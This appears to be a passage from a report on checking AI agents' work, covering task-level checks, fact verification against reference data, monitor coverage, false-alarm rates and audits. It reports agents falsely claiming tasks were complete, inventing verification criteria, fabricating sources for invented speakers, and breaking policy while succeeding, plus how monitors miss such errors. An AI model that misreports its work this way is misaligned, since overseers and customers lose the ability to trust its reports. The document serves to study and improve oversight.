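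In CodeActionBench, a much smaller share of Astra's failures included a false claim. But the tasks, tools and rules for ending a run were different, and 20 failures is a small sample, so neither figure is a general rate for the model.

The agents often had evidence that their claims of success were false. On 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge only the last camera images the agent had received. It recognised 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's, even though the judge for Codex used the same underlying model as the agent. Claude Code made 69.7 percent of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1 percent. The judge's results cover only false claims, so they don't show how often it would reject a task that had succeeded.

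Bai and colleagues then added checks after each attempt to grasp or place an object. The checks agreed with human labels 88.6 percent of the time, but they did little to improve performance on the task as a whole. The percentages in the table are theirs, and the counts are calculated from those percentages and the 60 episodes in each condition.

| Check after each grasp or placement | Tasks completed | Failed episodes with a completion claim |
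|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| Report a failed action to the agent | 73.3% | 13 of 16 (81.2%) |
| Report it and retry automatically | 66.7% | 15 of 20 (75.0%) |

The percentage of failures with a false claim fell, but the number of false claims hardly changed. With automatic retries, the percentage fell only because there were more failures. Only 2 of 32 automatic corrections recovered a failed grasp, so part of the problem was that the robot usually couldn't fix the failures the check found. There were too few episodes to rule out a modest benefit.

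But even perfect checks on each action wouldn't be enough to verify a whole task. In one run on a real robot, a Claude Code program placed three dominoes without checking their spacing and reported the task complete. A check on each placement could confirm that the domino was standing where the program had put it, but the task also depended on the distances between the dominoes.

In general, suppose an agent takes n actions, and a check after action i confirms its intended result pᵢ. The task's goal G follows only if

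- p₁, p₂, …, pₙ together are enough to bring about G; and
- every pᵢ that G depends on is still true at the end.

The first condition fails when the agent leaves out a necessary action. Suppose the customer wants her money back and the shop has already arranged to send a replacement. The agent refunds the $245 but never cancels the shipment. A read-back of the refund passes, and no check runs on the cancellation because the agent never attempted it. The second condition fails if the agent cancels the shipment and a later update to the order restarts it.

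A task-level check would run when the agent claims to have finished, and again at the payment deadline if the money hasn't arrived. It would confirm that the customer had received exactly $245, that no replacement was on its way, and that her other orders were unchanged. The shop has to derive these conditions from her request and its own policy, because a list of completed actions would leave out the shipment the agent failed to stop.

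## How are an agent's factual claims checked against reference data?

Agents also state facts that don't concern their own actions, such as the total on an invoice or the number of patients readmitted to a hospital. A receipt can show that an agent opened the invoice, but not that it reported the contents correctly. Checking such a statement usually takes five steps:

1. Split the text into single claims.
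2. Decide which claims are checkable.
3. Find the passage or record that could settle each one.
4. Compare the claim with it.
5. Return a verdict of supported, contradicted or not found.

For example, a supplier sends the shop an invoice that lists $800 for ten lamps, $300 for five mirrors and $45 for delivery. The total is $1,145, due on 30 April. A week later the supplier sends a corrected invoice, which moves the due date to 15 April and changes nothing else. An agent reads the first version and writes:

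> The supplier charged $800 for ten lamps and $45 for delivery, and the total is $1,415. Payment is due on 30 April. The shop has bought from this supplier since 2019.

This summary makes five claims. The amounts for the lamps and the delivery are correct. The total is wrong because the agent swapped two digits, and the due date matches only the outdated invoice. The shop has bought from the supplier since 2019, as the summary says, but neither invoice mentions it.

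### Errors before the comparison

The first sentence of the summary contains three claims, and "the total is $1,415" is ambiguous until the splitter specifies the invoice. Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. A careless splitter might shorten "the shop gets 2 percent off if it pays within a week" to "the shop gets 2 percent off". In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking and found no accepted criterion for whether a split preserves the truth of the original. They also describe mixed evidence on whether splitting improves accuracy, because splitting adds its own errors.

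Some claims can't be checked against reference data. "Delivery was expensive" is an opinion unless the shop has defined "expensive". "The supplier's prices are rising" looks factual but omits the products and the period. According to the survey, tools that make a claim self-contained can replace "it" with "the invoice", but they don't specify the period, the population or the version of the data. A checker that guesses these details may check a different claim from the one the agent made.

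The search for a reference can also fail. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions about US company filings and tested the search tool separately. Using six queries that returned five passages each, the tool found all the necessary evidence for 57 percent of questions, but for 10 percent of those about an investment manager's three largest holdings. A checker that relies on a similar search will often return "not found" for true claims.

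A claim's absence from the reference shows that the claim is false only if the reference is complete. The invoice lists everything the supplier charged for, and chairs aren't on it, so it contradicts "the supplier also charged for chairs". The invoice doesn't mention 2019 either, but that is no evidence against the claim about 2019.

### Four ways to compare

*Value matching* looks for the claimed value in the source. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu et al., 2026) describes a system from the software company FlowX.AI that tries an exact match, then a fuzzy match, and also looks for the value near a label such as "Total:". Without the label, a check would accept "the total is $800" even if the $800 in the source were some other amount. Fuzzy matching is useful for names, where "Ltd" and "Limited" mean the same thing, but risky for amounts, because $1,145 and $1,146 differ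 by only one character.

*Arithmetic constraints* test whether the numbers are consistent with each other. The invoice lines add up to $1,145, so $1,415 can't be the total. This check can also find errors in the source. If the supplier had printed $1,415 by mistake, value matching would pass but the arithmetic check would fail. However, if the software misses a line when it reads the invoice, the arithmetic check will reject a correct total.

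*Entailment models* predict whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. They can handle wording that differs from the passage's, such as "the lamps cost eighty dollars each", but they may miss two swapped digits.

*Solvers* are programs that determine whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, use one to check claims about company accounts. Their method fixes each input at its recorded value, calculates the expected result v, and requires the claimed result to be within rounding error. For the invoice total, the conditions are

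x₁ = 800, x₂ = 300, x₃ = 45, v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, |v − 1,415| ≤ 0.005.

The first four conditions make v equal to 1,145, which is 270 away from the claimed total, so the last condition fails. The solver can also report which conditions conflict. A simple sum doesn't need a solver, but one is useful when several rules interact, such as discounts that depend on both the date and the type of customer.

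The next table shows the verdicts these methods should return if they work as intended. The first four columns are based on the outdated invoice that the agent used. The last column repeats value matching with the corrected invoice and the shop's supplier file.

| Claim | Value matching | Sum of the lines | Entailment model | Solver | Value matching, current records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps cost $800 | Supported | Does not apply | Supported | Supported | Supported |
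| Delivery cost $45 | Supported | Does not apply | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Total is $1,415 | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Payment is due on 30 April | Supported | Does not apply | Supported | Supported | Contradicted |
| Customer since 2019 | Not found | Does not apply | Not found | Not found | Supported |

All four methods catch the wrong total but miss the wrong due date because that date matches the document they use for checking. The simplest method checks all five claims correctly once it has the right records.

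### Right number, wrong meaning

A value can appear in the correct document but refer to something other than what was asked. In one NumTrace question, GPT-6 Astra had to find how many shares the Point72 investment group held in Take-Two, a games company. The group held 2,854,645 shares, but the model answered 256, the number held by one firm in the group.

Zhu and colleagues check the number in each claim separately from its meaning, which covers the organisation, quantity, period, unit and scope it refers to. For Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at least 91.6 percent of the claims passed the number check in every type of filing. But 5.3 to 14.9 percent of each agent's claims passed the number check and failed the check on meaning, and these made up 68 to 82 percent of all claims that failed any check. On questions about the combined holdings of a group, fewer than half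 of the claims passed the check on meaning, though the benchmark has only nine usable groups.

The scoring program also failed some correct claims. After Zhu and colleagues corrected 18 types of scoring error, the share of Claude's claims that passed the check on meaning rose from 70.8 to 93.8 percent, though its answers hadn't changed. A financial analyst's review still put the program's false-failure rate at about 20 percent.

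Arithmetic mistakes seem to be much rarer. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 190 wrong answers from financial agents by earliest cause. Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence accounted for 76.3 percent, wrong definitions or formulas for 16.8 percent, and arithmetic or accounting errors for only 1.1 percent, or two answers. In one case, an agent calculating a segment's share of Caterpillar's revenue divided by the company's total revenue and got 19.1 percent. It should have divided by the revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5 percent. Repeating the agent's division would have confirmed the wrong figure. The percentages for each cause are approximate, because a single model call categorized each answer and nobody checked the labels.

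### Accuracy, delay and cost

Hall and colleagues compared VeriFin with three other checks on 600 questions about company accounts. The first uses a language model to judge each answer. The second, FinDVer, uses a language model to decide whether retrieved passages entail or refute the claim, which makes it the closest of the three to an entailment model. The third, VerifierFC, generates ten lines of reasoning and uses a trained model to choose the best. The table shows the results for answers written by Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, and by GPT-5.5. Accuracy is the share of decisions that were correct, and coverage is the share of answers on which the check reached a decision.

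| Check | Wrong Qwen answers accepted | Accuracy, Qwen | Coverage, Qwen | Accuracy, GPT-5.5 | Coverage, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 87 | 51.8% | 100% | 92.7% | 100% |
| FinDVer | 34 | 76.5% | 100% | 61.0% | 100% |
| VerifierFC | 27 | 69.8% | 28.7% | 95.9% | 40.8% |
| VeriFin | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% | 93.8% | 100% |

VeriFin did best on Qwen's answers, accepting 304 correct ones while the judge accepted 166. But judging by the published counts, GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers. VeriFin rejected all three, but 37 of its 40 rejections of GPT-5.5's answers were false alarms. Some of VeriFin's false rejections happened because it chose the wrong period, for example by comparing a correct figure for 2025 with data for 2026.

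The test also favours VeriFin, because the questions come from calculation rules in the filings that VeriFin reads. On another set of 403 questions, answered by GPT-5.5, the judge's accuracy was 92.1 percent and VeriFin's was 91.3 percent. VeriFin accepted none of the wrong answers, while the judge accepted 31, but VeriFin left a fifth of the questions undecided.

(The survey by Kekatos and colleagues credits VeriFin with rejecting 600 incorrect claims. In the test it refers to, there were 600 questions and 92 wrong answers, so this is another right number with the wrong meaning.)

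FinVerify combines a solver with checks on sources, dates, units and definitions. It accepts an answer only if every relevant check passes, and abstains when it lacks evidence. Guan and colleagues tested it on 357 longer answers, 190 of them wrong. FinVerify accepted 21 of the wrong answers, while an LLM judge accepted 120. But the counts imply that FinVerify accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, compared with 155 for the judge, so a firm using it would need people to review most of the correct answers.

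This comparison isn't entirely fair to either method. FinVerify could read financial tables that the judge couldn't, and its error categories came from the same 190 wrong answers. Both methods ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might change the results.

The main results in both studies cover accuracy and abstention but not delay or cost, which can be roughly estimated from the number of model calls. Once software has extracted the numbers, matching values and adding lines need no model. A judge usually needs one call per answer. FinVerify needs one for simple questions and several for longer answers, and VerifierFC needs ten calls, plus the model that chooses among them.

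### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a solver-based service generally available in August 2025. A customer turns its business rules into a formal policy, a language model translates the agent's answer into logic, and the service checks the translated answer against the policy. AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). But the guarantee can't cover mistakes in the translation, and AWS advises customers to test the translation with sample questions and answers.

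The solver may also be unable to determine whether a claim is true. Suppose the shop accepts returns of unopened lamps within 30 days, and the agent tells a customer who bought a lamp ten days ago that she can return it. The claim is true if the box is unopened and false otherwise. AWS's documentation page *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* labels this result "satisfiable". Other results cover ambiguous translations, text that the policy's variables can't express, and input too complex for the service's time limits.

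According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service reports its findings but doesn't block answers, so the customer's own software has to act on them. The service supports only US English.

AWS advertises accuracy of up to 99 percent, but that is a best case, and a shop shouldn't expect it with its own policy. There is also little evidence on how much delay the check adds. *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* reports that an education company reduced its response time from 8–13 seconds to 1.5 seconds, but those times cover the whole response rather than the check alone.

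### Faithfulness and truth

A claim is faithful if the retrieved text or data support it, and true if it agrees with the facts. A check that tests only faithfulness would pass the due date in the example, which matches the first invoice but is false and makes the shop pay late. It would also flag the claim about 2019, which is true and harmless but not supported by the retrieved text or data.

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes encountering this problem while working with a healthcare company whose agent turned insurance analysts' questions into database queries. A clinical reviewer asked for readmission rates since January 2024 among patients with congestive heart failure on Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's Original Medicare. The query ran without errors and returned a plausible number, but it included patients on Original Medicare, used an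 outdated list of diagnosis codes, and started a year too early.

The end-to-end evaluation missed all three errors because the query ran and its result looked reasonable. Comparing the agent's answer with the query result would probably have missed them too, since the result already contained the errors. To catch them, a check has to compare the query's dates and plan type with the reviewer's question, and the query's diagnosis codes with the current official list. Thoughtworks recommends checking the list's version and blocking any report that uses an old one.

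Thoughtworks sells this kind of work and gives no figures for how often such errors occur or how many its method prevents. The account is still useful as an example of a valid query that answered the wrong question.

### Links from claims to sources

An agent can also cite a source that doesn't contain the claim. Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call your eval can't* (2026) describes an agent that the company, which sells software-monitoring tools, built to help people plan their conference schedules. When its developer asked about famous speakers, the agent called getTracks, a tool that returns the conference's themes but no speakers. The agent then said that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage, and added a founder of Stability AI who doesn't exist. When asked how it knew about Altman, it claimed that getTracks had listed him.

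The agent's answer included invented speakers, but it looked well sourced because the trace showed that getTracks had run. Sentry proposes comparing every name in an answer with the tool's output and the table of speakers. Ordinary code can do this without an LLM judge. The check would have caught the invented speakers, but not a real speaker whom the agent had put in the wrong session. Sentry's developer doubts that anyone would think to write this check before seeing the failure.

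*From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes an execution record, which shows what happened during a run and what influenced the answer, from evidence tracing, which links each claim to the evidence that supports or contradicts it. This distinction explains the error, because the call to getTracks belongs in the execution record but supports none of the names. If the record shows only that content from a source may have reached a claim, the survey treats the link as a "candidate" until something establishes that the source supports the claim.

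A useful link for a claim in the invoice summary would give the document, its version and the supporting line. When the corrected invoice arrives, a program could find every claim that depends on the first version and check it again. Without the version number, the program would have to recheck every claim, or somebody would have to remember the old date.

Software can check part of the link between a claim and its source. FinVerify's model must supply an exact quotation for each number it uses, and ordinary code discards any quotation that isn't in the source or doesn't contain the number. This removes invented quotations, but the model can still misread the number's period or unit.

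Nobody has yet thoroughly tested the whole chain of links. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no benchmark in its catalogue that covers the whole chain, and few systems reported to protect their records from tampering.

### Which claims suit formal methods

Numerical claims are among the best candidates for checking against reference data. Kekatos and colleagues think solvers offer concrete gains when the claim is arithmetic and the inputs come from recorded data. They consider runtime monitors the technique in their survey that is most ready to deploy. But only 30 of the 121 works they survey apply formal or similar methods directly to fact-checking and related problems. Another 57 come from other fields and would need adapting.

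The main concern in the survey is that claims, like written policies, can be mistranslated into logic. A valid proof of a mistranslated claim may do more harm than an ordinary wrong answer, because people have more reason to trust a proof. Researchers have measured these errors in legal reasoning, but Kekatos and colleagues found no equivalent study for fact-checking.

A proof is also of little use if the search missed a document that would have changed the verdict. The survey proposes that a checker declare its sources and their cutoff date, and that a monitor detect any sources it skipped. No checker can guarantee full coverage of the web, but the shop could require a search of every invoice received from the supplier up to today, which would have found the corrected due date.

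Finally, a claim can be true and still mislead. Suppose the supplier kept its lamp prices the same but began charging for delivery. The statement "the supplier has not raised its lamp prices" would pass every check described here, even though the same order now costs the shop $45 more.

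## How much of an agent's behaviour can be checked?

The checks described so far work because a ledger, an order table or an invoice holds the right answer. Much of an agent's work leaves no such record, and even when a record exists, a check can fail to use it. Coverage is the share of an agent's errors that the installed checks would catch. To catch an error, the checks need four things to go right:

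1. The monitor observes the action or statement that contains the error.
2. A reference exists that could expose the error.
3. The reference is current and correct.
4. The check detects the mismatch.

If O, R, C and D stand for these four events, then

coverage = P(O) × P(R | O) × P(C | O, R) × P(D | O, R, C),

where P(R | O) is the probability that a reference exists for an error, given that the monitor observed it.

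Suppose the shop's monitor observes 95 percent of errors, and 60 percent of those have a reference. Of those references, 95 percent are current and correct, and the check detects 90 percent of the mismatches. Coverage is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.49, so the checks miss about half of the errors. Observing every error would raise coverage only to 51 percent, while finding references for 80 percent of observed errors would raise it to 65 percent.

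Each probability has to be conditional on the ones before it. Suppose the shop observes half of all errors and has a reference for half of all errors. If it logs only payments and has references only for payments, the same errors meet both conditions, so the share that meets both is 50 percent. If it logs only emails and has references only for payments, the share is zero. Multiplying the two figures would give 25 percent in both cases.

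Conditioning also prevents double counting. If engineers measure the detection rate on all errors, including those without a reference, the missing references have already lowered that rate, so multiplying it by 0.60 would count them again.

### What "95 percent of calls monitored" leaves out

If an operator monitors 95 percent of an agent's tool calls, the other 5 percent could still contain a third of the errors if they come from a new tool that nobody has tested properly. Observing a call is also different from checking that it was correct. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposed method for building company agents, warns that raw telemetry cannot show whether behaviour was correct. It recommends comparing every live run with a library of expected scenarios and a written contract for the agent.

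A monitor that checks every conversation can still miss every defect. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An LLM judge scored every conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had flagged none of the conversations.

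In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a possible bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the customer's cart or the order confirmation step. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

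The judge also didn't compare the agent's total with the cart data that the tools had returned, which it needed to do to catch a wrong total. The exact numbers probably won't carry over to other systems, because this is one company's system, test software generated the conversations, and nobody checked all 125 notes. However, the faulty connection between judge and gate is easy to reproduce, and reporting how many calls were monitored would not reveal it.

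### Work with and without a reference

In the worked example, missing references reduce coverage more than anything else, and the number missing depends on the work. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of what agents can do in different environments, automatic checks are strongest where the state is structured, as in database fields, test results and transaction receipts. A program generally can't test goals such as making a document accurate or treating a person fairly by checking a single condition.

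| Reference | Example of agent work | Usual substitute until or unless a reference is available |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Changing a customer's address in a database | None needed, because a read-back settles it |
| Delayed | Forecasting December lamp sales; predicting which patients will return to hospital | The accuracy of past forecasts, and a check of the input data |
| Partial | Writing code that passes an incomplete set of tests | More tests and a human code review |
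| None | Choosing the tone of an apology; choosing a business strategy | Ratings by people, or by an LLM judge with written criteria |

A common obstacle to checking is that the ground truth arrives late. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report that drew on three workshops and 87 papers, lists missing ground truth as a barrier. It cites research that describes correct labels for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". If a shop uses a model to forecast December sales, it may have replaced the model by the time the sales figures arrive, so the figures would test a model it no longer uses.

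Acting on a prediction can also change or hide the outcome needed to check it. Suppose an agent predicts that a patient will return to hospital, the hospital sends a nurse to her home, and she stays well. The prediction looks wrong, but the nurse's visit may have prevented the return. If a lender's agent rejects an applicant, nobody learns whether she would have repaid the loan. The operator could ignore a random sample of predictions and see what happens. A shop can reasonably do this when stocking lamps, but a hospital would have trouble justifying it.

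Tests are the most familiar partial reference. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a study of monitors that decide when to restart a coding agent, ran a set of tests after every action. It reports whether the tests passed rather than whether the agent resolved the problem, because any set of tests checks only a finite number of cases.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) turns this gap into a benchmark for monitors. One part contains code that departs from its documentation without changing any existing test result. Another contains important decisions that the requirements don't cover. For example, the shop may ask for a discount function without specifying whether half a cent rounds up or down. No test can check the rounding until somebody decides which the shop wants.

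Even work without an overall reference usually has some checkable parts. The shop can check that an apology email gives the right refund amount and promises nothing the policy forbids, but it can't look up whether the apology is tactful. It therefore shouldn't treat a pass on those checks as evidence of good tone. An LLM judge can assess the tone, although its errors may correlate with the agent's.

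### When the agent builds its own criterion

An agent with no reference to check its work against may construct one and then report that its work passed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, observed this on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks graded by tests the agent can't see. They ran the model Kimi K3 on 63 tasks in the openJiuwen agent framework, and it failed 45. The agent finished with a report in 35 of these failures, and in all 35 it claimed to have verified every specified requirement.

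At most 18 of the 53 similar claims can have come from the 18 successful runs, so at least 35 (66 percent) came from failed runs. A reader who saw only the reports would have been right more often by assuming failure than by believing these claims.

In one task, an agent had to design a game console whose simulated video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent didn't have the image, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the design's output with the model's. Its repairs reduced the mismatch more than a hundredfold. It then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the design's output, found no difference, and took this as proof of an exact match.

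openJiuwen prompted the agent to check all the requirements again. The agent spent seven more turns on this, used the same faulty comparison, and again reported an exact match. The grader found 123 of the 61,440 pixels wrong. With the same model in a different framework, the agent removed the remaining defect and passed every test, so the task was possible without the reference image.

In three of the 35 cases, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on something else, such as a defect in its own test. Each time, the grader failed the work because of that discrepancy.

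These figures cover one pairing of model and framework, with one run per task, and the researchers reviewed the reports by hand. Other pairings may produce fewer false claims. But every agent on this benchmark has to build its own criterion, so the cause isn't specific to Kimi K3.

Li and colleagues recommend giving agents checkable criteria where the task permits. An agent may then satisfy the criterion without doing the task, for example by writing code that handles only the tested inputs. This is less likely when the reference is outside the agent's control and covers the whole requirement. A shop can safely tell its payment agent that the bank's records must show a payment of exactly $245, because the agent can't produce that record without paying. For code, where the tests are always incomplete, the operator can disclose some tests and keep others hidden.

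### Correct results with broken rules

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a run a corrupt success if the agent reaches the state that the benchmark requires but violates a rule on the way. For example, an agent might cancel the right booking after telling the passenger about a fee that doesn't exist. A state comparison would pass this run because the database is correct.

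They tested three models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, with four runs of each task. GPT-5 then judged every run on six questions:

- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it said it had done?
- Did it report data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's wishes?
- Did it answer her questions?

A successful run counted as corrupt if the answer to any of them was no.

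| Agent's model | Retail tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Airline tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes were therefore corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. On retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark, but lower when violations counted against them. GPT-5 completed 58 percent of retail tasks in all four runs, but only 24 percent in all four runs without a violation.

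The models broke different rules. On airline tasks, 78 percent of Kimi's violations involved the policy, which it either misdescribed or disobeyed. Mistral often made arithmetic errors in refunds or invented flight details. After a customer confirmed an action, GPT-5 sometimes promised to take it but never made the tool call. An operator with receipts for tool calls could catch GPT-5's broken promises with ordinary code, but would need the written policy to catch most of Kimi's violations.

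The study's main weakness is that it relies on an LLM judge that was also one of the models under test. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed 94 to 95 percent of them. Removing the false positives would lower GPT-5's airline figure from about 27 to 25 percent and Mistral's from about 78 to 74 percent. For actions the policy forbade, they compared the agent's calls with the list of expected calls, and the comparison supported the judge in 155 of 171 cases.

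These checks all started from violations that the judge had reported, so they don't show how many it missed, and the true share of corrupt successes could be higher. The definition of corrupt success is strict, since an unanswered question counts as much as a forbidden cancellation. The models tested are no longer the latest. An operator who copies the method can check compliance only with written policies, because a judge that reads only those will miss violations of unwritten rules.

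### Why most alarms can be false

More sensitive checks can catch more errors, but they usually produce more false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, all with a usable reference, and 1 percent are wrong. A check that detects 90 percent of the wrong actions and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the correct ones would flag 90 wrong actions and 198 correct ones.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
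- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198
- Precision: 90 / (90 + 198) ≈ 31 percent

So more than two-thirds of the alarms are false, although the check gives the right result on about 98 percent of actions. There are 99 times as many correct actions as wrong ones, and even a low false-alarm rate on such a large group produces many alarms. Precision falls further as the agent improves:

| Wrong actions | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
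|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm in the example, the 288 alarms take 24 hours, and 16.5 of those hours go to actions that were correct. If the check is a gate, it also delays 198 legitimate payments until they are reviewed. If reviewers tired of false alarms let a third of the real errors through, the system stops 60 of them instead of 90. Coverage therefore also depends on review, and the 49 percent calculated earlier would fall to about 32 percent.

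*We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites computer security as a precedent. Security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 percent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Reviewing an agent can be harder. At a bank, for example, a reviewer may have to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against a customer.

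Tests of detectors often understate the share of alarms that are false, because they contain far more bad cases than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch about 80 percent of attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one when 2 percent of runs were attacks.

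The detector's precision also depended on which harmless runs were in the test. It was 11.7 percent when all of them were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all of them were "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. A shop that wants to predict how many alarms it will get therefore has to test a detector on its own traffic, including unusual but valid refunds.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict an unethical action before it happens, reports results at a realistic rate of 8 percent bad cases. It calls a monitor informative if it catches at least 75 percent of bad cases and at least 70 percent of its alarms are correct. A monitor that just meets both conditions raises false alarms on about 2.8 percent of harmless cases. If only 1 percent of cases were bad, about 21 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Half of the alarms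 from Advani's classifier were correct in a test where 7 percent of runs were bad, and that share would also fall if bad runs were rarer.

To make half of the alarms correct in the 10,000-action example, the shop would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.9 percent without missing more errors. A second, more careful check of the flagged cases can help. If it confirms 95 percent of the true alarms and only 5 percent of the false ones, about 86 true and 10 false alarms remain, and precision rises to about 90 percent. The second check can't recover the ten errors that the first one missed, and it will help less if the two checks make the same mistakes.

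### Estimating what the checks miss

The number of alarms is a poor measure of how many errors an agent makes. In the example, the check flags 2.88 percent of actions while only 1 percent are wrong. If a is the share of actions flagged, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

error rate = (a − f) / (r − f) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. It recovers the true rate here, but it is sensitive to mistakes in f when errors are rare. If f were really 2.5 percent and the shop still assumed 2 percent, the formula would give an error rate of 1.6 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a more extreme case, where 0.1 percent of items break a rule and an LLM wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, so about half of the flagged items are false positives. Zhang and colleagues, whose gate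 flagged nothing, point out that the correction can't help in that situation.

The shop can measure f by reviewing its alarms and a sample of correct actions. To measure r, it must find errors that the checks missed, most directly by auditing a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose an auditor examines 300 of these cases and finds no errors. If a share p of all unflagged cases were wrong, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The shop can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of unflagged cases are wrong. For n cases without an error, the 95 percent bound is roughly 3/n.

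In the example, a bound of 1 percent still allows for 97 missed errors among the 9,712 actions the check leaves unflagged. The check caught 90 errors, so the auditor can't rule out that it missed more than it caught. It actually missed only ten, but to lower the bound to 0.1 percent, the auditor would have to examine about 3,000 unflagged actions and find no errors. The shop can examine large payments more often than small ones, as long as it allows for this when it calculates the overall error rate.

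An audit also needs better evidence than the check had. To catch the decimal-point error, for example, the auditor has to start from the complaint and the order, not the ledger. This takes longer, which is a reason to audit a sample properly instead of repeating a quick check on everything.

Another method is to plant errors and count how many the checks catch. The shop might copy 200 past refunds into a test system, change the amount or order number in each, and run its checks on them. This gives an estimate without waiting for real errors. But planted errors are often easier to catch than the agent's own, as the discussion of shared causes showed. The benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* suggests making them harder to catch by planting changes that pass every existing test. Feeding the errors straight into the check measures only detection, while sending them through the test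 system's ordinary tools also shows whether the monitor observes them.

Complaints are the easiest way to find missed errors, because customers report them without being asked. Each justified complaint about an error that the checks didn't flag identifies a miss, and the shop can trace which step failed. However, the share of reported errors that the checks had flagged is a poor estimate of coverage, because customers never see the errors that a gate blocks. They also have little reason to report errors in their favour, such as receiving $245 instead of $24.50.

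Asking for feedback doesn't fully solve this. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research showing that users may not report problems if reporting takes too much effort or if they don't know they can. A shop could instead telephone a random sample of customers, which would be closer to an audit than relying on complaints.

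### The cost of records, and who holds them

All of these methods need records of what the agent did. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring. More logging only partly solves this, because it costs money and each company can log only its own systems.

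Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities, retrieve credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would cost too much to be practical. They don't estimate the cost, which will depend on how much detail the bank keeps. Checks against ground truth often need very little data. To read back a refund, the shop only needs to store the request number, order, amount and status. It can keep these for every refund and save the full trace only for flagged cases and a random sample.

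Running the checks also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, once added 23 percent to the computing cost. Anthropic reduced this to about 1 percent by running a light check on all traffic and sending only suspicious cases to the expensive one. This reduces coverage, because errors that the light check misses never reach the expensive one. If the light check catches 80 percent of errors and the expensive one confirms 95 percent of those, the pair catches 76 percent.

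They also suggest borrowing two practices from network security: recording only a sample of the traffic and monitoring high-risk systems more closely. Sampling can estimate how often something happens, but it is a poor way to stop individual errors. If the shop recorded one action in 1,000, its 10,000 actions would produce about ten records, which would probably include none of the 100 errors. Monitoring by risk makes more sense for payments. The shop could check every refund above $100 and only sample the agent's internal meeting notes.

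Without such a plan, operators may monitor whatever is easiest to record. Workshop participants called this the streetlight effect, after the tendency to search where the light is good. It can raise the share of calls monitored while most harmful errors remain undetected.

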